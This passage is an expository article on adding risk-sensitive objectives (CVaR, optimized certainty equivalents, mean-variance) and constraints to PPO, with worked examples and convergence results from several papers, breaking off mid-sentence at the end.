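# Adding risk-sensitive objectives and constraints to PPO: methods and convergence guarantees

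## Reinforcement learning, PPO and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The usual aim is to maximise the average reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used methods for this. Its focus on the average is a drawback when rare failures have serious consequences.

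Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average return with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps some quantity, such as a robot's speed, within a limit. Either aim can justify a new learning algorithm, but it takes less work to leave PPO nearly unchanged and put a wrapper around it, an outer procedure that rewrites the reward and updates a few extra variables between PPO's runs. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) presents a wrapper that handles risk and constraints together, and proves a convergence theorem for it.

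### States, actions and returns

At each time step $\tau = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent (the program that acts) is in a state $s_\tau$ and takes an action $a_\tau$. For a walking robot, the state might consist of joint angles and speeds, and the action might be the torques applied to the joints. The agent then receives a reward $r(s_\tau, a_\tau)$, and the environment moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes these probabilities, so the policy is written $\pi_\theta$.

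The return of an episode, which is one run of the policy from its start, is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The ordinary objective is the expected return,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^\tau r(s_\tau, a_\tau)\right].$$

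There is a second way to write this objective, and much of the later theory depends on it. Let $p_\pi^\tau$ be the distribution of the state and action at step $\tau$ under policy $\pi$. The occupancy measure is the discounted mixture of these distributions,

$$\nu^\pi = (1-\gamma)\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^\tau p_\pi^\tau.$$

The weights add up to 1, so $\nu^\pi$ is itself a probability distribution. Lee and colleagues describe it as the distribution of the state and action at a random time. Draw a time $T$ that equals $\tau$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^\tau$, run the policy, and record the state and action at step $T$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the draw lands on step 0 with probability 10%, on step 1 with 9%, on step 2 with 8.1%, and so on. The expected return is then a plain average over one such draw, up to a constant factor:

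$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}[r(s,a)].$$

The choice between the return of a whole episode and the reward at one randomly drawn step matters for measures of risk but not for averages.

### One cycle of PPO

PPO is a policy-gradient method. It uses samples to estimate how the expected return changes with $\theta$, then adjusts $\theta$ to increase that return. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the cycle that a training run repeats.

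PPO starts each cycle by running several copies of the current policy, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, in parallel for a fixed number of steps and storing the resulting sequences of states, actions and rewards, called rollouts.

PPO then estimates how good each action was. A second network, the critic, predicts the expected return $V(s)$ from any state $s$. The advantage of an action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A positive advantage means the action was better than what the policy does on average in that state. The simplest estimate of the advantage, $r_\tau + \gamma V(s_{\tau+1}) - V(s_\tau)$, adds the reward received to the critic's discounted prediction for the next state and subtracts its prediction for the current one. PPO implementations usually combine these estimates over many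 steps.

The policy update then makes several passes over the same batch, shuffled into small portions (minibatches), with one gradient step for each portion. Each step raises the clipped objective

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\tau\left[\min\left(w_\tau(\theta)\hat{A}_\tau,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_\tau(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_\tau\right)\right], \qquad w_\tau(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}.$$

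Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\tau$ is the average over the batch, $\hat{A}_\tau$ is the estimated advantage, and $w_\tau$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. (Schulman and colleagues write $r_t$ for this ratio, which is easy to confuse with the reward.) The clip function replaces any ratio outside $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ with the nearest endpoint, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is a common choice. The critic trains on the same batch to reduce its squared prediction error. After the last pass, the program discards the data and collects the next batch with the new policy.

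For example, suppose that an action had probability 0.30 under the old policy and an estimated advantage of +2. Raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that point, the term stays at 2.4 and contributes no gradient. For an action with the same old probability and an advantage of −2, the term is constant once the probability falls below 0.24. Because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has moved too far in the direction favored by the advantage. If earlier steps have instead lowered the first action's probability to 0.15, its unclipped term is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is less than the clipped value of 1.6. The objective uses the smaller value, so the gradient remains and later steps can raise the probability again.

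PPO can still change the policy by a large amount, even with clipping. Clipping removes the gradient that would push a sample's ratio further outside the clipping range, but the same network produces all the probabilities, so updates for other samples can still move that ratio out of the range.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping matters on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82 on average. The main alternative, a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, scored between 0.62 and 0.74 depending on its settings. With neither, the average was −0.39. One task, a simulated running cheetah, scored so low that it pulled this average below zero, so the figure probably overstates the damage on a typical task, but taking many steps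 on one batch without clipping or a penalty is still clearly risky.

PPO's data become outdated within a cycle as the policy changes. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, compare PPO with A2C, an older method that takes a single gradient step per batch. The first step of a PPO cycle matches an A2C step because every ratio equals 1 and the gradient of the clipped objective agrees with the true policy gradient. This agreement weakens as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and the theory of when PPO converges is still incomplete.

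PPO is easy to wrap because it needs only states, actions and one number per step, and that number does not have to be the original task's reward. Any objective that can be written as an expected discounted sum of per-step numbers can therefore be used with PPO without changing the clipped objective or the critic.

### Rare losses and the average

A policy whose reward $Z$ equals 1 with probability 0.95 and −9 with probability 0.05 has a mean reward of $0.95 - 0.45 = 0.5$. A method that maximises the mean should choose this policy over one that always earns 0.4, even though one draw in twenty brings a loss of 9. The mean also barely constrains how large the rare loss can be. A reward of 1 with probability 0.995 and −99 with probability 0.005 has the same mean.

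People tend to judge gambles with the same mean differently. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the example of choosing between a certain payment of 50 and a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 50, but most people take the certain payment.

One old remedy is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, but variance does not distinguish gains from losses. The first reward above has variance 4.75, and so does its negative, which is usually −1 and occasionally +9. Safety usually calls for a measure that depends only on the worst outcomes.

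### CVaR and the optimised certainty equivalent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\beta$ is the average of the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. At $\beta = 0.1$ the worst tenth of the example consists of all the losses, which have probability 0.05, and an equal share of the gains:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(Z) = \frac{0.05 \times (-9) + 0.05 \times 1}{0.1} = -4.$$

The policy that always earns 0.4 has a CVaR of 0.4, so the ranking of the two policies reverses. A smaller $\beta$ makes the objective more risk-averse. The other policy's CVaR equals its mean, 0.5, at $\beta = 1$, falls to 0 at $\beta = 0.5$, and is −9 at $\beta = 0.05$ and below.

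Sign conventions for CVaR differ between papers. CVaR comes from finance, where outcomes are often losses and a high value is bad. Lee and colleagues keep that convention and write the reward version as $-\mathrm{CVaR}^\beta(-Z)$, which is the quantity computed here. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the $\beta$-quantile. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state this form only for continuous distributions, and it can give the wrong value for others. In the example, the 10% quantile is 1 and every outcome is at or below 1, so this form would give the mean of all outcomes, 0.5.

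Averaging a tail directly is awkward for a learning algorithm, because which outcomes belong to the tail depends on the policy. A different formula gets around this with one extra number. The optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) of a random reward $Z$ is

$$\mathrm{OCE}_g(Z) = \sup_{t \in \mathbb{R}} \left\{\, t + \mathbb{E}[g(Z - t)] \,\right\}.$$

Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced the idea in 1986 and connected it to the modern theory of risk in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007). The utility function $g$ is concave and nondecreasing, with $g(0) = 0$ and a slope of 1 at zero. If $g$ has a kink there, 1 lies between its left and right slopes. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain the formula in terms of consumption. Someone who expects an uncertain income $Z$ consumes $t$ today, values the remainder $Z - t$ through $g$, and chooses the best $t$.

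CVaR is the member of this family with $g(u) = -\frac{1}{\beta}(-u)_+$, where $(x)_+$ stands for the larger of $x$ and 0. The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \sup_t \left\{\, t - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[(t - Z)_+] \,\right\}.$$

Here $t$ is a threshold. Outcomes above it add nothing extra, and every unit of shortfall below it is penalized by $1/\beta$. In the example, at $t = 1$, the only shortfall is 10 units with probability 0.05, and the expression equals $1 - 10 \times 0.05 \times 10 = -4$, as before. No other threshold gives a higher value, because the expression rises with $t$ between −9 and 1, where it equals $0.5t - 4.5$, and falls above 1, where it equals $5 - 9t$.

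The best threshold $t$ is a $\beta$-quantile of the outcomes. Raising $t$ by a small amount adds that amount to the expression and subtracts the same amount multiplied by $1/\beta$ and by the probability of an outcome below $t$. The two changes cancel when that probability is $\beta$. The quantile may not be unique. At $\beta = 0.05$, the expression is −9 for every $t$ between −9 and 1.

What the extra variable buys is that, for any fixed $t$, only an ordinary expectation remains.

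Other choices of $g$ give other measures. Wang and colleagues list the mean, CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) adds a mixture of the mean and CVaR. The last column below gives the value of each measure for the example reward.

| Measure | $g(u)$ | Value | Best $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
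| Mean | $u$ | $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ | any | 0.5 |
| CVaR | $-\frac{1}{\beta}(-u)_+$ | average of the worst fraction $\beta$ | $\beta$-quantile | −4 ($\beta = 0.1$) |
| Mean and CVaR mixed | $\kappa (u)_+ - \left(\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{\beta}\right)(-u)_+$ | $\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[Z] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)$ | $\beta$-quantile | −1.75 ($\kappa = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$) |
| Entropic risk | $\frac{1}{\eta}(1 - e^{-\eta u})$ | $-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta Z}]$ | the value itself | 0.18 ($\eta = 0.1$) |
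| Mean-variance | $u - cu^2$ up to $u = \frac{1}{2c}$, then $\frac{1}{4c}$ | $\mathbb{E}[Z] - c\operatorname{Var}(Z)$ | the mean | 0.26 ($c = 0.05$) |

For small $\eta$, entropic risk is close to the mean minus $\eta/2$ times the variance, which is why the last two rows use $c = \eta/2$. The remaining difference, 0.18 against 0.26, comes mostly from the distribution's skew, because the exponential weights the rare large loss more heavily than the variance does. The mean-variance utility has to go flat at $1/(2c)$, because the quadratic would otherwise start to fall and more reward would count as worse. Its value in the table is therefore exact only if $Z$ never exceeds its mean by more than $1/(2c)$, which holds in the example.

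For all these measures, the OCE of a guaranteed amount is that amount, adding a constant to $Z$ adds the same constant to the OCE, and the OCE never exceeds the mean, since $g(u) \le u$. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also report a formula due to Ben-Tal and Teboulle, in which the OCE is the lowest value, over alternative probability distributions, of the mean of $Z$ plus a penalty for the distribution's distance from the true one. For CVaR the penalty is zero as long as no outcome becomes more than $1/\beta$ times as likely, and infinite otherwise. In the example, the worst alternative distribution raises the probability of the loss from 0.05 to 0.5, and the mean becomes $0.5 \times (-9) + 0.5 \times 1 = -4$. So a policy with a good CVaR still has a good mean if bad outcomes are up to ten times as common as the model assumes.

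### Constraints and their prices

A constrained problem has one reward to maximise and others that must reach a set level. With $V_i(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of a reward $r_i$, it reads

$$\max_\pi\ V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge c_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Many papers state the constraints as costs that must stay below a limit, which is the same thing with the signs reversed. The Lagrangian folds the constraints into the objective:

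$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_0(\pi) - \sum_{i} \big(c_i - V_i(\pi)\big)\,\lambda_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the penalty for every unit by which a policy falls short of the level $c_i$, and the bonus for every unit by which it exceeds that level.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates Lagrange multipliers with the problem of minimising $x^2$ subject to $x \ge 1$. The Lagrangian is $x^2 + \lambda(1 - x)$, and its minimum over $x$ lies at $x = \lambda/2$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives $x = 0$, which breaks the constraint, while $\lambda = 3$ gives $x = 1.5$, which is further inside it than necessary. The correct value is $\lambda = 2$, which gives $x = 1$. This value is also the rate at which the constrained minimum of $x^2$ rises as the limit is raised, which is why economists call it a shadow price. Moving the limit from 1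 to 1.01 raises the minimum from 1 to about 1.02, or 2 per unit.

In reinforcement learning, the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers is, apart from a constant, the expected discounted sum of the single reward $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) calls this combination the Lagrangian reward, though it studies long-run averages instead of discounted sums.

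A constraint can also apply to a measure of risk. Suppose that the task is to maximise the mean while keeping $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ at −1 or above, and that only the two policies from the example are available. The Lagrangian is $0.5 + \lambda(-4 + 1) = 0.5 - 3\lambda$ for the risky policy and $0.4 + \lambda(0.4 + 1) = 0.4 + 1.4\lambda$ for the safe one. The risky policy has the higher value when $\lambda = 0$, but the safe one does once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.023.

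Theorems about such problems usually assume Slater's condition, which holds when some policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies every constraint by a margin $\xi > 0$, so that $V_i(\bar\pi) \ge c_i + \xi$ for all $i$. In the two-policy example, the safe policy provides a margin of 1.4. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes the condition as mild because practitioners usually know a policy that is strictly within the limits. That is often reasonable, since a robot that stands still keeps to any speed limit. But the condition fails for a limit of exactly zero on a cost that cannot be negative, such as a count of collisions, because no policy has an expected cost below zero. Someone who wants no collisions has to set a small positive limit for the condition to have a chance of holding.

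## Turning a risk objective into an ordinary reward

Maximising an OCE involves two maximisations, one over policies and one over the threshold $t$ inside the formula, and they can go in either order. With $Z^\pi$ for the random reward that policy $\pi$ earns,

$$\max_\pi\, \mathrm{OCE}_g(Z^\pi) = \max_t \left\{\, t + \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}[g(Z^\pi - t)] \,\right\}.$$

On the right-hand side, the inner problem holds $t$ fixed, so PPO or another standard method can solve it. The outer problem is a search for one number, $t$. Lee and colleagues note that when rewards are bounded, the search can stay between the smallest and largest possible values.

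The simplest wrapper alternates between the two problems. It runs the current policy, sets $t$ to the best value for the outcomes it observes (their $\beta$-quantile for CVaR, their mean for mean-variance), and then has the solver improve the policy at that $t$. Let $F(\pi, t)$ stand for $t + \mathbb{E}[g(Z^\pi - t)]$ and let $t_k$ be the best threshold for policy $\pi_k$. Then

$$\mathrm{OCE}_g(Z^{\pi_{k+1}}) \ \ge\ F(\pi_{k+1}, t_k)\ \ge\ F(\pi_k, t_k) = \mathrm{OCE}_g(Z^{\pi_k}).$$

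The first inequality holds because the OCE uses the best threshold for the new policy, which may not be $t_k$. The second holds as long as the solver does not make the policy worse at $t_k$, in which case the objective never falls.

The alternation can still get stuck. In the earlier example, a risky policy earns 1 with probability 0.95 and −9 otherwise, a safe one always earns 0.4, and the objective is now CVaR at $\beta = 0.1$. If training starts from the risky policy, the best threshold for it is $t = 1$. At that threshold the risky policy scores −4 and the safe one scores $1 - 0.6/0.1 = -5$, because its reward always falls 0.6 short of the threshold. The solver therefore keeps the risky policy and the threshold stays at 1, giving a CVaR of −4 even though the safe policy's is 0.4. Starting from any threshold below about 0.89 would have led to the safe policy, so a wrapper needs either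 a good initial threshold or a wider search over $t$.

### Three places to measure risk

We have not yet specified the random quantity $Z$. Return-based risk uses the total reward of an episode. Per-step risk uses the reward at a randomly drawn time step, whose distribution comes from the occupancy measure. Recursive risk applies the risk measure at every stage to the value of the remaining steps.

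The choice can change the CVaR by a factor of ten. The table shows this for three processes with undiscounted ten-step episodes, in which each step has a cost of 0 or 1. In the clustered process, a tenth of the episodes have a cost of 1 at every step, and the rest have no cost. In the spread process, exactly one step in each episode has a cost of 1. In the independent process, each step has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. The CVaR is taken at $\beta = 0.1$ and stated as a cost, so higher is worse.

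| Process | Per-step | Whole episode | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Spread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 2.85 | 10 |

In all three processes, a randomly drawn step costs 1 with probability 0.1, so every step in the worst tenth costs 1 and the per-step figure is 1. The mean cost of an episode is also 1 in all three. But the worst tenth of episodes cost 10 each in the clustered process and 1 each in the spread one. Per-step risk doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how often costs occur, not on whether they occur together.

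Per-step CVaR can even rank two processes in the wrong order for someone who cares about whole episodes. If the clustered process has bad episodes 9% of the time instead of 10%, its per-step CVaR falls to 0.9, which is better than the spread process's, but its episode CVaR is still 9.

### Carrying a budget through the episode

For return-based risk, $g(Z - t)$ depends on the episode's total reward and does not in general split into a sum of per-step rewards. A wrapper can instead give zero reward until the last step and then give $g(Z - t)$. This alone is not enough, because the best action may depend on how much reward the episode has already accumulated.

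*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* demonstrates this with a two-step problem. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and leads to the same second state. There the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The objective is CVaR at $\beta = 0.25$.

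A Markov policy chooses each action from the current state alone, so its choice cannot depend on the first reward. If it always gambles, half of the worst quarter of episodes return 0 and the other half return 1, so the CVaR is 0.5. If it always takes the certain payment, every episode in the worst quarter returns 0.5, so the CVaR is again 0.5. Choosing at random between the two does no better, because the CVaR of a mixture never exceeds the higher of the two values. A policy that gambles after a 0 and takes the certain payment after a 1 returns 0 in an eighth of episodes and 1.5 in the rest, so its CVaR is 0.75.

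The remedy is to add one number to the state, the remaining budget. It starts at $b_0 = t$ and falls by each reward received:

$$b_{\tau+1} = b_\tau - r_\tau, \qquad \text{final reward} = g(-b_H),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. After the last step, $-b_H$ equals the return minus $t$, so the expected final reward is exactly $\mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)]$. In the test problem the right starting budget is 1.5. After a first reward of 1, the budget is 0.5 and the certain payment covers it in full, while the gamble would leave a shortfall of 0.5 a quarter of the time. After a first reward of 0, the budget is still 1.5. The certain payment now leaves a shortfall of 1 every time, and the gamble leaves 1.5 a quarter of the time, or 0.375 on average. The agent gambles, as the best policy should.

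*A Reductions Approach* proves that this works for every OCE. For some starting budget, the policy that maximises ordinary expected reward in the enlarged problem also attains the best OCE among all policies, including those that depend on the full history. The budget's update rule is known and deterministic, so there are no extra dynamics to learn. The construction extends Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 construction for CVaR.

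*Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) presents a wrapper of this kind called ROSA. It covers CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance, and it allows discounting. Discounting requires adding a second number to the state, the current discount $\gamma^\tau$, because the same reward uses up less of the budget later in the episode. In each round, ROSA collects a batch of episodes and estimates the best $t$ from their returns. It then adds the running total and the discount to every recorded state, moves the transformed reward to the end of each episode, and passes the result to PPO or another solver for one or more updates.

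The delayed reward makes it harder to tell which actions mattered. To measure this effect, Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues trained for the ordinary expected return on a small navigation task, with and without the transformation, using 20 runs per setting. The transformation slowed learning somewhat but did not change the final performance. It affected PPO and TRPO, an older method that limits the size of each policy change, less than two methods that reuse data from past policies, probably because PPO and TRPO estimate advantages over many steps. The reward function also changes whenever $t$ does, so a critic trained in one round is out of date in the next. One way to deal with this is to give the networks $t$ as an input.

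On a simulated walking robot with noisy actuators, PPO and TRPO improved steadily on mean-variance, entropic risk and a mild level of CVaR. Both struggled at the stricter CVaR level, where few sampled episodes lie in the tail. ROSA also alternates between $t$ and the policy, so it can get stuck in the way described above. Its convergence claim covers only a local optimum, and Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues expect the starting policy to determine which optimum it reaches.

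### A global guarantee and its price

*A Reductions Approach* avoids that problem by training for all thresholds at once. Each episode starts with a budget drawn uniformly from a set $\mathcal{B}$ of possible returns, and a single policy learns what to do at every budget. The wrapper then picks the starting budget $b$ that maximizes $b + \hat V(s_0, b)$, where $\hat V$ is the estimated value in the enlarged problem. In the example of the risky and the safe policy, the learner would find that the safe policy is best at a budget of 0.4, which scores 0.4, and the risky one is best at a budget of 1, which scores −4. It would therefore choose the budget of 0.4.

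This requires assuming that the total reward of an episode can take only finitely many values, all in $\mathcal{B}$ (the discrete-return assumption). The assumption is needed because policy-gradient methods do not actively explore unfamiliar states, so their convergence theorems require a starting distribution that already covers the relevant states, which here include every budget.

With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the global convergence theorem bounds the average shortfall over $K$ rounds:

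$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathrm{OCE}^\star - \mathrm{OCE}_k\right) \ \le\ \frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{K}\left( G\,\mathrm{Reg}(K) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k \right).$$

Here $\mathrm{OCE}^\star$ is the best possible value and $\mathrm{OCE}_k$ is the value in round $k$. $G$ is the largest absolute value of $g$ on the interval from −1 to 1, which is $1/\beta$ for CVaR. $\mathrm{Reg}(K)$ is the total shortfall of the solver's policies from the optimum in the enlarged problem, relative to the scale of the rewards, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the average error of the value estimates. For natural policy gradient, a method related to PPO, $\mathrm{Reg}(K)$ stays below a constant times $H$ with a tabular policy and exact values. The average shortfall in OCE then shrinks in proportion to $|\mathcal{B}|H/(\beta K)$.

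The factor $|\mathcal{B}|$ can make the bound too loose to be useful. An episode of 1,000 steps with a reward of 0 or 1 at each has 1,001 possible returns. An average value error of 0.001 would then add 2 to the bound, which is more than the range of the returns. The assumption fits the paper's example of a medical task whose only reward is the patient's condition at discharge. A robot with continuous rewards would need its returns rounded, and finer rounding makes $|\mathcal{B}|$ larger.

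A companion theorem concerns improvement from one round to the next. It does not say that the OCE itself rises. The quantity that rises, up to an error of $|\mathcal{B}|\varepsilon_k$, is

$$\max_{b \in \mathcal{B}}\left\{\, b + V^{\pi_k}(s_0, b) \,\right\},$$

which is a lower bound on the OCE when the value estimates are exact. It is only a lower bound because it uses the starting budget as the threshold, and some other threshold may suit the resulting returns better. The true OCE can therefore dip in a round in which the bound goes up. The total gap between the two over all rounds is at most $|\mathcal{B}|\,G\,\mathrm{Reg}(K)$, so large dips cannot go on indefinitely if the solver converges.

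The paper lists PPO among the solvers that meet its conditions, but it analyses only natural policy gradient in detail. The experiments use two versions of PPO that penalise the distance between the old and new policies. On the two-step test problem, both versions reached the optimal CVaR of 0.75 over five runs. They first levelled off at a Markov policy after about 2,000 steps and took about 8,000 to get past it. The policy network received the budget as a set of on-off inputs, one for each possible value. When it received the budget as a single number instead, training was less stable and often diverged. This may be a problem in larger tasks, where a separate input for every budget is impractical.

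### Why the original state has no simple recursion

Most reinforcement learning methods, including PPO's critic, rely on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors. For the expected return this works because an average of averages is again an average:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

CVaR lacks this property. The worst tenth of episodes need not include the worst tenth of what can follow from each later state. In the clustered process, an episode belongs to the tail exactly when its first step incurs a cost, whatever happens afterward. The lack of this property also affects decisions. In the two-step test problem, the best action in the second state depends on a reward that the state does not record.

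A recursion does exist if the state carries a risk level instead of a budget. For a fixed policy that may depend on the history, and leaving out the immediate reward and discounting,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_y(Z \mid s) = \min_{\xi}\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y\,\xi(s')}(Z \mid s').$$

The weights $\xi(s')$, which lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average to 1, make bad successors more likely and good ones less likely. If a successor becomes twice as likely, its risk level doubles, because a larger share of what follows it is in the tail. This dual decomposition was attractive because the risk level always stays between 0 and 1, while a running total may be unbounded, and because a single solution seemed to provide the best policy for every initial risk level. Chow and colleagues based an algorithm on it in 2015, and many later methods followed.

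Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions*, found problems in which that algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain that the failure arises when the policy chooses actions according to the risk level $y$. In one example, the first step leads to state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and the initial risk level is 0.5. In $s_1$, the policy takes action $a_2$ if $y \le 0.5$ and action $a_1$ if $y$ is higher. In actual episodes $y$ stays at 0.5, so the policy takes $a_2$ in $s_1$, and the worst half of the episodes is exactly those that pass through $s_1$.

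To evaluate this correctly, the recursion would have to put all its weight on $s_1$, which raises the risk level there to 1. But the policy switches to $a_1$ at that level, so the recursion never combines full weight on $s_1$ with $a_2$, and the CVaR it computes is too high. Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion can overestimate the true CVaR but never underestimate it, and overestimation is the worse error for a safety measure. Markov policies, whose actions do not depend on $y$, do not have this error.

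The decomposition also fails to provide a single policy that is optimal for all risk levels. In the same example, the initial levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a risk level of 0.5 in $s_1$, but each requires a different action there. No deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the risk level can be optimal for all three. A better algorithm would not help, because the problem is in the decomposition itself. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, as methods that keep a running total already do.

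Recursive risk measures change the objective so that a Bellman equation holds again. The value of a state becomes $V(s) = \max_a \{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{OCE}_g(V(s'))\}$, with the OCE taken over the random next state, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, studied how much reward an agent loses while learning under such an objective. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, bound the number of samples needed. For CVaR, $S$ states, $A$ actions and a tolerated error $\epsilon$, their method finds a near-optimal policy from about $SA/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6\beta^2)$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that reliable learning is impossible when $g$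 takes the value $-\infty$ anywhere. However, risk aversion compounds from step to step under a recursive objective. In the independent process of the table, the recursive CVaR is 10, the cost of an episode in which all ten steps go wrong, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Recursive risk is also awkward to add as an outer loop around PPO, because every state and action has its own best $t$ and a single outer variable cannot represent them all.

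### Transforming each reward separately

Per-step risk avoids most of these complications. Because it is an OCE under the occupancy measure, the transformation applies to each reward on its own:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_\pi\, \mathrm{OCE}_g\big(r(s,a)\big) = \max_t\, \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau\Big(t + g\big(r(s_\tau,a_\tau) - t\big)\Big)\right].$$

For CVaR, the new reward is $t - \frac{1}{\beta}(t - r)_+$. At $t = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of −1 becomes −10 and a reward of 5 becomes 0. The state doesn't have to include a budget, the agent receives the new reward at every step, and the ordinary Bellman equation holds for fixed $t$.

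*Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Bonetti, 2022) introduced the per-step CVaR, and a journal article, *Risk-averse optimization of reward-based coherent risk measures* (2023), followed. In each round, the algorithm collects a batch, sets $t$ to the discount-weighted $\beta$-quantile of the individual rewards, and runs PPO or TRPO on the transformed reward. Bonetti proves that the per-step CVaR never falls from one round to the next. Lee and colleagues point out that this analysis requires an exact solution of the inner problem. For improvement alone, the inequalities at the start require only that the new policy be no worse than the old one at the current $t$. PPO guarantees neither condition, and the algorithm can still get stuck at a poor threshold.

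For any fixed $t$, the constant $t$ in the transformed reward adds the same amount at every step and does not change which policy is best. However, Bonetti found that training on a simulated hopping robot was more stable with the constant included. The critic's predictions carry over from one round to the next, and keeping $t$ in the reward keeps their scale steady while the threshold moves.

An earlier wrapper did the same for variance. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the mean of the per-step reward minus $c$ times its variance. Written directly, the reward for this objective is $r - c(r - \bar r)^2$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's own mean reward. The reward function would then change with every change in the policy, and standard methods assume that it does not. Zhang and colleagues replace the square of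 the mean with a maximum over one extra number, $\bar r^2 = \max_y (2y\bar r - y^2)$. For fixed $y$ the reward is

$$r - c\,r^2 + 2c\,y\,r,$$

and the best $y$ is the current mean reward. This is the fixed-$t$ reduction again, with $y$ in the place of $t$ and $g(u) = u - cu^2$, apart from a constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that the objective never falls. They also prove that with neural-network policies the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero along the way, on the assumption that each round solves its inner problem exactly.

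Their $g$ has no flat part, though, so sufficiently high rewards count as worse than moderate ones. Bonetti gives an example in which a simulated gardening robot has to reach a goal without running onto grass where people walk. Going onto the grass ends the task and always brings the lowest possible reward. At high levels of risk aversion, the mean-variance objective ranks the policy of going onto the grass first, because its reward hardly varies. The per-step CVaR never ranks it first, since no policy can score below one that always gets the minimum.

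### What the per-step bound gives up

Someone who cares about whole episodes may still use per-step risk as a substitute, because it provides a guarantee. Bonetti proves that

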